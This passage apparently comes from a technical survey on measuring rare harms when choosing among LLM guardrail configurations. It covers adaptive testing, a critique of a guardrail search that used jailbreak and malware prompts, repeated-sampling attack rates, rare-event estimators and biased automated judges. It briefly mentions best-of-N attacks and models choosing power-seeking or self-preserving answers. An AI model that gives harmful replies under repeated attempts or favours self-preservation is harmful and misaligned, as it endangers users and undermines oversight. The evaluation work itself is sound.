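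Adaptive testing looked more promising in a comparison of two systems. Kher and colleagues chose the prompt that would reduce the combined uncertainty most, and ran it on both systems. In a simulation with an average of one test for every two prompts on each system, this method identified the better system in 84% of runs, while taking the prompts in turn did so in 73%.

### When every candidate has to be measured

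Halving saves tests by no longer testing the candidates it drops, which is a mistake if their results also count. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) gives an example from route planning. Neural networks generated many routes for each of 240 problems and kept the shortest. The aim was to reduce the total excess length over all the problems, but halving used most of its adaptive budget on 30 to 60 problems.

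When extra attempts helped a network about equally on every problem, halving did 7.6% worse than an equal split. For two other networks, where the benefit varied much more between problems, halving did 6% and 10% better. Even then, a simple rule that used the results of 20 attempts per problem to divide the remaining attempts once did at least as well as halving on average. A developer who must report a harm rate for every configuration, or for every category of harm, is in a similar position and should not use halving to choose which ones to neglect.

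### What replayed results can show

The experiments by Zhou, Xie, Srinivasan, Kher and their co-authors all rely on *replay*. Researchers collect and store a large set of results, then let each method uncover them one at a time. They can check each method's answer against the full data, and repeating a simulated search hundreds of times takes almost no compute. Replay is therefore a good way to compare schedules on data similar to the stored results.

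Measuring an allocation's gain on the same data used to plan it can exaggerate the benefit. Bae first planned an allocation using noisy averages of stored attempts and measured a gain of 2.2 to 2.6% on the same averages. The exact gain was 1.1 to 1.6%. When Bae planned on one half of the attempts and measured on the other half, the gain was only 0.2 to 0.5%, because half the data produced a worse plan.

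Adaptive testing sometimes brings almost no benefit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) replayed human comparisons of chatbots and tried to direct judgments towards the most informative kinds of prompt. This did not help on Chatbot Arena, where the information was spread thinly over many prompts. On a smaller benchmark, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. The paper adds that such results from a fixed pool of judgments may not predict how a live adaptive method would behave.

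At low harm rates, the stored answer may be wrong. Suppose two configurations have harm rates of 0.1% and 0.15%, and a complete table contains 1,000 tests of each. The safer one will show fewer harmful replies only about half the time, and the other will look safer about a quarter of the time. A method could therefore match the table and still choose the wrong configuration. None of these replays used a table of rare harms, so their savings of 85% or more are weak evidence of what a method would save when harms are rare.

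Replay also cannot simulate an attacker who adapts, because the table has no replies to the new prompts the attacker would write after a refusal.

### Abdulkadir's guardrail search

Abdulkadir ran a live search over guardrails for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so this experiment is the closest of all to the developer's problem. The system prompt had four optional passages. Two warned against *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules, and two forbade help with malware. The filter was a classifier that estimated the probability that an exchange was harmful. It replaced the reply with a fixed refusal if that probability was at least 0.5 in "mild" mode or at least 0.8 in "strict" mode.

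Each of the 48 configurations answered 50 requests for malware, 50 well-known jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. For configurations without guardrails, the classifier marked as harmful 48% of the exchanges for malware requests, 98% for jailbreaks and 42% for harmless requests.

Abdulkadir then repeated the search with Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to suggest which settings to try next. It minimized a weighted score:

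0.4 × malware rate + 0.4 × jailbreak rate + 0.1 × harmless requests flagged + 0.1 × response time

Optuna ran 24 trials with 10 prompts from each set, and Abdulkadir re-scored the best five on all 150 prompts. The paper concludes that Optuna reliably finds the best configurations with about a tenth of the tests and an eighth of the time.

The count of tests overstates the saving because it leaves out re-scoring. The full grid used 48 × 150 = 7,200 tests. The trials used 24 × 30 = 720, a tenth as many, but re-scoring used another 5 × 150 = 750. The total of 1,470 is about a fifth of the grid. Nearly every test took about 7 to 9 seconds, so the saving in time also looks too large if it includes the re-scoring.

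Noise is a more serious problem. With 50 prompts, a malware rate near 47% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, while the malware rates across the table have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. Because all configurations ran on the same prompts, chance alone should produce a spread somewhat below 7 points. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be real, but the table gives no reliable way to identify them.

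For example, the paper reports that the strict filter cut the malware rate from 48% to 38% when the system prompt had no safety passages, a net change of five prompts out of 50. By Srinivasan and Menzies' calculation, this result would not be significant even if the filter changed the outcome on only five prompts, all in its favour. With other system prompts, the malware rate sometimes rose when Abdulkadir added the strict filter, and the average reduction was under 3 percentage points.

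Averages over many configurations are more informative, because each test then helps to measure every setting it includes. These are the averages over 15 of the 16 system prompts:

| Filter | Malware flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| "Strict" (0.8 or more) | 47% | 92% | 28% |
| "Mild" (0.5 or more) | 44% | 90% | 22% |

Despite its name, the "mild" filter blocks more than the "strict" one because its threshold is lower. With the mild filter, the malware rate was lower than the unfiltered rate for 13 of the 16 system prompts and the same for the other three. This is the clearest effect in the data, although it was measured on only 50 malware prompts.

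Averaged in the same way, the results show no benefit from the malware passages. Without a filter, the malware rate was between one and two percentage points higher with each passage than without it. With the mild filter, the average rate was 43.5% with or without each passage.

The evidence for combining system prompts with filters is equally weak. Abdulkadir's example is a combination of all four passages with the mild filter, which reduced the share of harmless requests flagged to 22%, but the mild filter alone had the same result. One other combination reached 16%, a difference of three requests out of 50.

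That metric does not measure usefulness either, because a configuration that refused every harmless request could score very well on it. Abdulkadir would have needed to count helpful answers to find out whether the guardrails made the model less helpful.

The harm rates are doubtful because the same classifier served as both filter and judge. In mild mode, the filter replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal, yet the judge still marked 38 to 48% of malware exchanges and 88 to 90% of jailbreaks as harmful. Unless the judge used a lower threshold than the filter, it must have flagged the refusals, perhaps because it scored each one together with a hostile prompt. Reading a few dozen of the flagged exchanges would show whether it flagged refusals.

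The experiment can't show whether Optuna is a good tool. The claim that it is reliable rests on a single search, with no comparison to random choice. Twenty-four different configurations picked at random from the 48 would include at least one of the true best five about 97.5% of the time. With 10 prompts, the standard error of a malware rate is about 16 points, so the winner's curse probably affected the choice of the top five. Re-scoring them on more prompts was a sensible precaution.

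A weighted score also hides that no configuration did well. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead looks for the guardrail prompt that lets through the most harmless queries while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a stated limit with high probability. Every configuration in Abdulkadir's table had a measured jailbreak rate of at least 88%, so none would have met any sensible limit, and the developer would have had to design better guardrails or check the judge.

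Abdulkadir's filters acted only on finished replies, so stored replies could have been rescored under each filter mode. The same 7,200 tests would then have provided 450 replies for each of the 16 system prompts, with 150 prompts in each set instead of 50. This would have reduced the standard error of a malware rate from 7 percentage points to 4. Rescoring would also have prevented the cases where the strict filter appeared to increase harm, because both modes would have judged the same replies.

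## Measurements: how rare harms are spread across prompts and repeated samples

Abdulkadir ran each configuration once on each prompt, as most safety evaluations do. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful reply on the next.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT collection and gave each one to five models 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0. They also recorded each model's *greedy* reply, the one it writes when it always picks the most likely next word.

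| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples, not the percentage of replies that were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore reach 74% even if it refused most of the requests counted 99.9% of the time. The figures show that a refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence that a model will always refuse, and that models with similar greedy results can differ greatly under repeated sampling.

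### When the ranking reverses

In the reversal mentioned earlier, Llama-3.1-8B at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but failed on more after 1,000 samples per request. These are different models, but two configurations of one model could reverse in the same way.

Suppose configuration X always gives a harmful reply to 2% of requests and never to the others, while configuration Y has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, Y looks 20 times safer. After 20 attempts per request, both have given at least one harmful reply to about 2% of requests. After 1,000 attempts, X is still at 2%, but Y has reached 63%.

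Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different situations. If most users ask once, the developer should compare average harm rates, which don't depend on the number of attempts, and Y is better. If attackers can retry a request 1,000 times, X is better. A halving schedule that tests each prompt once would probably drop X in an early round, so before eliminating any configurations, the developer has to decide how many attempts to allow for.

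The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini. The one that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

A developer with 200 tests per configuration could run 200 prompts once each or 20 prompts ten times each. Let θ be the probability of a harmful reply to one prompt. With m prompts and k samples of each, the variance of the measured harm rate is

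Var(θ)/m + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(mk)

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and only more prompts can reduce it. The second comes from randomness in the replies and depends only on the total number of tests. For a fixed total, the variance is therefore lowest with one sample per prompt.

Suppose the harm rate is 10% and half of the total variance of 0.09 comes from differences between prompts. The standard error of the estimated rate is 2.1 percentage points with 200 prompts tested once each and 5.0 points with 20 prompts tested ten times each.

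This assumes that new prompts are free. If a new prompt costs c times as much as another sample, the best number of samples per prompt is

k = √(c × E[θ(1 − θ)] / Var(θ))

In the example, if a prompt costs 25 times as much as a sample, it is worth drawing five samples per prompt. Repeated sampling also wastes less when the developer compares two configurations on the same prompts.

Angell and colleagues provide another reason to favour more prompts. They had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that a rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%, though the typical effect is smaller. A sample of 20 replies to that rewording would almost certainly have included a harmful one, whereas 10,000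 replies to the original wording would almost certainly have included none.

The developer needs repeated samples to learn how many requests will fail at least once in many attempts. One reply per prompt gives the average of θ but not how θ varies across prompts, so it could not distinguish X from another configuration with a 2% harm rate on every request.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

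Temperature is one of the settings a developer may want to compare, and the published measurements seem to conflict.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, 7.8% of requests received different labels across the five seeds at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Yet full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies.

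Several other studies found that harm rises with temperature:

- In *SafeChain* (2025), a safety score for the reasoning model R1-7B fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.
- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a sharp rise in attack success above a temperature of 0.8 on one set of prompts.
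- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) compares temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Attack success rose with temperature for most models, but by very different amounts.

The effect also depends on the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased harm in models based on Llama and had no discernible effect in models based on Mistral. *Code Red!* (2025) describes an automated search for the decoding settings that made ten models most harmful on programming tasks. Ten search steps per model barely changed their harmfulness, though temperature mattered more than the other three settings.

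Part of the disagreement probably comes from using different measures of harm. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so θ is close to 0 or 1 for each request. A higher temperature moves these values towards the middle. The model now occasionally gives a harmful reply to some requests it always refused, and occasionally refuses some it always answered. The average harm rate can therefore fall while more requests produce at least one harmful reply.

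*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that judging an attack by a single greedy reply makes models look more robust than they are. Counting repeated samples could also change the models' safety ranking.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found a similar difference between one sample and several. They took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the new replies were still refusals. But depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts drew at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal within ten samples. (Such a reply is not necessarily harmful, and the test set included harmless prompts.)

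Larsen suggests incoherent text as another possible explanation. A high temperature can produce rambling that neither refuses nor helps, which lowers the compliance rate without making the model safer. Howard and colleagues limited this problem by excluding very unlikely words during sampling. Larsen also counted partial help separately, so partial help may have risen even if full compliance fell.

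A developer comparing temperatures should label incoherent replies separately and give each configuration the same number of attempts per prompt. At temperature 0, most of the budget should go to new prompts, because repeating a prompt adds little. Replies can still vary at that temperature. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

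Larsen also estimated how many samples each request needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched the most common label among five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. Using three replies raised the figure at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. These numbers are useful for deciding whether a model usually refuses a request, but not for rare harms, because a request that draws a harmful reply 20% of the time would still count as refused.

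The other common decoding settings seem to matter less than temperature. Top-p and top-k, which limit the next word to the most likely candidates, had no significant effect in *SafeChain* and a smaller effect than temperature in the 2026 study of reasoning models. If a developer can vary only one decoding setting, temperature is probably the best choice.

### Importance sampling

When harmful replies are rare, plain sampling spends almost the whole budget on refusals. *Importance sampling* instead draws replies from a second model, called the *proposal*, that produces harmful replies more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model writes reply x, q(x) the probability that the proposal writes it, and h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. After k replies, the estimated probability of harm is

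(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal does so once in 10. If the proposal makes every harmful reply 1,000 times more likely, each one gets a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 replies from the proposal are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 replies came from the tested model instead, there would be no harmful reply among them about 95% of the time.

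The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the tested model can. In practice, the proposal also has to produce them in roughly the same proportions as the tested model. If it almost never writes one kind of harmful reply that the tested model does write, replies of that kind will have a very large weight the few times they appear. Most runs will miss them and give an estimate that is too low.

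Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of each tested model as the proposal. They tuned each proposal on 10% of the requests, then used it for all of them. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They found similar savings for flattery and invented facts, and the savings were largest where the behaviour was rarest.

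Their check is less informative for the rarest harms. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which contain only one harmful reply on average when the probability is one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful replies in those samples. The saving also does not count the work of building and tuning the proposal. That work requires access to the model's weights, which developers who rent a model from another company usually lack.

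### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Importance sampling estimates the risk from a prompt the developer already has. After release, users will send many prompts that nobody has tested, and the most dangerous of them may account for much of the harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk from these prompts with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Their method has four steps:

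1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line: ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds, so one prompt in 10,000 is forecast to have a probability above 4.6%, and one in 100,000 above 13%.

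Jones and colleagues assume the straight line. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and they assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, so the forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt.

In the main experiment, language models wrote prompts asking about 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

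Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated each probability from 100 to 500 sampled replies, and the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. This test covered only substances for which each of 100 prompts drew a harmful reply less than half the time. To reduce testing, Jones and colleagues suggest dropping prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst, since only the ten highest scores affect the line.

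Another experiment varied the system prompt instead of the user prompt, using 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities. For each one, Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of this probability for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no tested system prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one. Such forecasts would suit a company that lets its customers write their own system prompts. They would not suit a developer choosing one system prompt from a list, who needs to find the safest, because they concern the most dangerous.

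Jones and colleagues also tried the method on a budget problem. A tester with a fixed amount of computing power wants to find the most dangerous prompt, and can generate prompts with either of two models, one of which uses 10 to 100 times as much computing power as the other. The tester tries 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, forecasts the worst prompt each would produce with the full budget, and gives the whole budget to the more promising one. Across 223 versions of the problem, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The improvement is modest, though picking the wrong model matters little when both are about equally good.

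Angell and colleagues combined the two ideas by using importance sampling to estimate each prompt's probability. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, which made this an easier test than predicting the risk from new requests.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

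Weighted Ensemble sampling, a technique from molecular simulation, needs no proposal. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to language models. The tested model writes every word itself, but the method pauses it at intervals and moves effort towards the partial replies that look most likely to become harmful:

1. Start N replies, each with a weight of 1/N.
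2. Let the model extend every reply by a few words.
3. Group the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in harm.
4. Give each group about the same number of replies by copying some and deleting others, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial replies look dangerous, with a combined weight of 1%. After step 4, there are 500 dangerous-looking replies, each with a weight of 0.00002. If 5% of them end in harm, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002, or 0.05%. Plain sampling would also give 0.05% on average, but a sample of 1,000 replies would usually contain one harmful reply or none.

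Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the replies. The grouping does affect the variance, which is σ²/N for large N. The method needs fewer samples than plain sampling only when σ² < p(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, and it then reduces the number needed by a factor of p(1 − p)/σ².

On one story-writing prompt for a very small model, with a harm probability of about 1 in 80,000, that factor ranged from 0.18 with random grouping to 2.16 with the best method, which grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by the judge's score. Grouping only by the judge's score for the unfinished reply gave 0.38, probably because the first few words rarely show where a reply is heading. The best method helped only about as much as doubling the budget, and its estimates still had a standard deviation 1.6 times their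 average.

The same experiment casts doubt on the efficiency gain from importance sampling. Liu and colleagues ran their own implementation of Angell's method with the same total budget of 14,336 samples. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the best Weighted Ensemble version. Importance sampling also did worse than plain sampling, which would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ with that budget. A rival's implementation on one prompt is limited evidence, but it shows that a developer cannot count on a 10- to 20-fold efficiency gain.

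Liu and colleagues also tested requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples and five runs each. For three categories of harm, the average Weighted Ensemble estimate differed from the reference value by 14 to 26%, compared with 31 to 129% for Angell's method. The results do not include plain sampling with the same budget, but its spread can be calculated. At harm rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, plain sampling would have done about as well as Weighted Ensemble or better. At 0.25%, its standard deviation would have been more than twice as large. Weighted Ensemble therefore seems worthwhile only when harm is rare.

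Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. A proposal tuned to one kind of harm may rarely produce a kind that the developer adds later. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition and reused the old samples, the error of Angell's method grew from 3% to 58%, while the errors of the Weighted Ensemble versions stayed at or below about 14%. With Weighted Ensemble, a developer who expects to revise the judge's instructions could reuse the old samples.

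### Extrapolating to more attempts

The method of Feng and colleagues, called SABER, predicts how many requests will fail after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. They assume that θ, the probability of a harmful reply to each request, follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of harmful replies to each request then determines the best-fitting values. If F(n) is the share of requests that have failed at least once after n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

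F(N) = 1 − (1 − F(n)) × (n/N)^α

Two configurations with the same failure rate after 100 attempts can have very different predicted rates after 1,000. Suppose 60% of requests have failed after 100 attempts and 40% have not. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share that has not failed by 0.40, so the predicted failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 84%. If α is 0.1, the predicted rate is only 68%, because many of the remaining requests have an extremely small probability of failing on each attempt.

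Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge on 159 requests. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's measured rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points because it puts the chance of a harmful reply at zero for any request that produced none in 100 attempts.

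The prediction stayed fairly accurate with less data. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.1, and with 40 requests the error was 2.9 points. Using 50 attempts instead of 100 raised it from 1.8 points to 2.3. Feng and colleagues also predicted how many attempts it would take for 95% of requests to fail. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

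The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not describe an attacker who learns from each refusal. The Beta distribution may also be wrong. It implies that every request will eventually produce a harmful reply, but *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports data that no single Beta distribution could fit, because many requests produced no harmful reply in 100 attempts. The paper adds a group of requests whose probability of harm is exactly zero. This lowers the prediction for large numbers of attempts, perhaps by too much, because 100 harmless replies are compatible with a harm rate of up to 3% (by the rule of three), and many requests in Angell's study produced a harmful reply only after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

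### Using the estimates to compare configurations

All four methods were designed to measure the risk of one system, and choosing among 16 configurations makes further demands on them.

| Method | What it estimates | What each configuration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Harm probability for a known prompt | A suitable proposal, and the probability of each reply under both models |
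| Extreme-value forecasting | Highest harm probability among many untested prompts | A probability estimate for each test prompt, and a newly fitted line |
| Weighted Ensemble | Harm probability for a known prompt | Control over partial replies, and internal activations for the best version |
| SABER | Share of requests that fail after more attempts | Repeated yes-or-no labels, and a newly fitted α |

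SABER is the easiest to use for this purpose. It needs only labels, so it works with rented models and with any filter, as long as repeated attempts are independent. If its errors for two configurations are independent and about as large as in the experiments, the predicted difference will typically be off by 2 or 3 points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a configuration at 68% from one at 84%, but not to distinguish two that are nearly equal.

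Importance sampling is harder to apply. A new system prompt or temperature changes p(x), so the developer has to recompute every weight and probably retune the proposal. In principle, the developer could reuse one set of replies for several similar system prompts, because only p(x) differs between them. None of these studies tested this, and the weights would become erratic if the system prompts led to very different replies.

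A filter that blocks finished replies is simple to include if the developer can run it on the proposal's replies. Harmful replies that the filter blocks count as harmless, and the weights stay the same. But the proposal may mostly produce obvious harms that the filter catches, which leaves few replies to measure the harms that get through. If the system generates a new reply after each block until one passes, the probability that the user receives a reply x that passes becomes p(x) divided by the share of replies that pass. The developer then also has to estimate that share for each filter.

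The savings may also be too small. In the example with harm rates of 0.1 to 0.3%, sequential halving needed about 370,000 tests to keep its error at 1.5%. Even if a 10- to 20-fold saving applied to averages over many prompts, the developer would need 18,500 to 37,000 tests, far more than the 3,200 available. The racing methods would also need new confidence intervals, because their usual Hoeffding intervals assume scores between 0 and 1, and a weighted score can exceed 1.

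Another risk is that estimation errors differ between configurations. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating how often small models produce a particular word, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often returned zero because they never found an input that produced the word. Another tended to give estimates that were too high. Which method scored best depended on whether the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An error that multiplied every configuration's estimate by the same amount would not affect the choice between them, but a mistaken estimate of zero for one configuration would make it look like the safest.

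These methods are therefore better suited to comparing the last two or three candidates than to initial screening. Before relying on one, the developer can test it on a milder failure that occurs in about 1% of replies, for which a few thousand plain samples give a reliable estimate. If the method and plain sampling rank the finalists differently on that failure, there is little reason to trust the method's ranking on rarer harms.

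## Judge error: when automated scoring favours some configurations

Judge errors that are equally common for every configuration narrow the measured gaps but leave the ranking unchanged, as noted earlier. To see what they cost, suppose the judge misses a share m of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. A configuration with a true harm rate p then has an expected measured rate of

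p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the judge has the same miss rate m and false-alarm rate f on two configurations, the measured gap between them is the true gap times (1 − m − f). With a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the 10% and 15% configurations in the running example would be measured at 12.5% and 16.25%. The developer would then need about twice as many tests to tell them apart.

### A judge that misses polite harms

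Now suppose the 10% configuration answers bluntly and the 15% one politely. The judge detects every harm from the blunt configuration but only half of those from the polite one, perhaps because the polite one's dangerous answers open with a warning that resembles a refusal. The polite configuration's measured harm rate is then 7.5%, while the blunt one's is still 10%.

| Tests of each | Wrong choice, accurate judge | Wrong choice, biased judge |
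|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 6% | 81% |
| 800 | about 0.1% | 96% |
| 3,200 | under one in a million | 99.98% |

More tests make the wrong choice nearly certain with this judge, whereas they would make the right choice more likely with an accurate one. A Hoeffding race would drop the safer configuration after about 37,600 tests of each. Its 5% error limit would not prevent this, because that limit applies only to the judge's labels.

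The ranking reverses here if the judge misses more than a third of the polite configuration's harms. If that configuration had a harm rate of 11%, missing just over 9% of its harms would be enough. Bias is therefore most likely to reverse the ranking when candidates have similar harm rates, and adaptive methods test those candidates most.

### One classifier as filter and judge

The bias is extreme when the same classifier, with the same threshold, both filters and judges the replies. The filter has already blocked everything the judge would flag, so the measured harm rate is zero however many harmful replies get through.

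For example, suppose 30% of a model's unfiltered replies are harmful. Filter 1 catches 60% of them, leaving a true harm rate of 12%. Filter 2 catches 90%, leaving 3%. If the developer uses the first classifier as the judge, Filter 1 scores 0%. Filter 2 scores about 1.8%, if the judge also catches 60% of the harms that Filter 2 misses. The filter that lets through four times as much harm wins. (Abdulkadir's search also used one classifier in both roles.)

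A different classifier is a better judge, but it may share some blind spots if its developers trained it on similar data. Human labels don't depend on that training data. Accurate reviewers who label 100 randomly chosen replies from each configuration would identify the safer filter about 99% of the time.

### Why scores alone cannot settle the choice

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine a judge's cheap, biased scores with a limited number of human labels, called *audits*. In each round, the developer tests one configuration and gets the judge's score, F, for perhaps $0.01. The developer then decides whether to pay perhaps $0.20 for an audit, which gives the human score, Y. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The judge's bias can differ between configurations and between individual outputs, and the developer doesn't know it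 in advance.

Their first theorem states that no method can reliably find the best configuration from the judge's scores alone. Restated for harm, the proof uses two configurations and a judge that flags half the outputs of each. In the first, 80% of the flagged outputs are harmful and none of the others are, for a harm rate of 40%. In the second, all the flagged outputs are harmful and so are 20% of the others, for a harm rate of 60%. If the two configurations swapped places, the judge's scores would look the same. Any method that uses only those scores must therefore choose the wrong configuration at least half the time in one of the two arrangements, however many tests it runs.

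The theorem allows the bias to take any form. But a developer who has good evidence that the bias differs by at most one percentage point between configurations could still trust a measured gap of five points, apart from sampling error.

### Why auditing suspicious outputs misleads

To save human time, a developer might audit every output that the judge flags and only a tenth of the rest. Out of 1,000 polite outputs, the judge flags 75, all harmful, and misses another 75 harmful ones. Auditing a tenth of the 925 unflagged outputs finds about 7.5 of those missed harms. About 49% of the audited polite outputs are harmful, compared with 53% (100 out of 190) for the blunt configuration, so the polite configuration still looks safer even though every human label is correct.

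Ao and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a plain average of audited outcomes can converge to the wrong value, and even give the wrong ranking, no matter how many audits the developer runs. In their proof, two configurations have true quality scores of 0.5 and 0.625, but their audited averages approach 0.75 and 0.25 as audits of low-scoring outputs become rarer.

The remedy is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which counts each audited output in inverse proportion to its chance of being audited. If A is 1 for an audited output and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of an audit, the estimated harm rate is the average over all outputs of

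F + (A/π)(Y − F)

The first term is the judge's score and the second corrects it. Each missed harm that an audit finds among the unflagged outputs counts as ten, because the developer audited only a tenth of them. For the polite configuration, the correction adds about 7.5 × 10/1,000, or 7.5 percentage points, to the judge's 7.5%. This gives an estimate of 15%, which matches the true rate.

For this to work, the developer has to choose each output for audit at random, with a known probability, and record that probability. The probability can depend on the judge's score but not on the human label, and it can never be zero. If the developer never audited unflagged outputs, no weighting could account for the harms among them.

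Combining many machine scores with a small set of human labels in this way is a form of *prediction-powered inference*. Its benefit depends on where the judge errs. Auditing a random 10% of 800 outputs from each of the two configurations would take 160 human labels and lead to the wrong choice about 7% of the time. Labelling 200 outputs from each by hand gives almost the same reliability with a quarter as many outputs, but takes 400 labels.

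### PP-LUCB

PP-LUCB, the algorithm of Ao and colleagues, runs LUCB on these corrected estimates. It keeps LUCB's rules for choosing which two configurations to test and when to stop, and adds a rule for audits. After each test, the judge scores the output, and the developer audits that output with some probability. The probability depends on how unreliable the judge has been on similar outputs, and never falls below a set minimum.

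The audit rule follows *Neyman allocation*, which makes the audit probability proportional to the square root of the judge's average squared error. If the average squared error is five times as large for one kind of output as for another, the algorithm audits the first kind about 2.2 times as often. In the polite example, this would move audits away from the flagged outputs, where the judge is always right.

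Ao and colleagues proved that PP-LUCB keeps the chance of a wrong choice below a set limit under any audit rule that respects the minimum. The proof also allows for late audit results by widening the intervals while labels are pending.

The guarantee requires wide intervals when the audit probability can be low. If the minimum is 10%, a single audited error can count as ten, so the intervals have to allow for corrections between −10 and 10. The bound on total cost contains the factor 1/4 + 1/π², where π is now the minimum audit probability. If an audit costs 20 times as much as a judge's score, the bound for auditing 10% of outputs is about 11 times as high as the bound for auditing all of them. Actual costs may be far below either bound, but the theory does not show that selective auditing saves money.

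### How PP-LUCB performed

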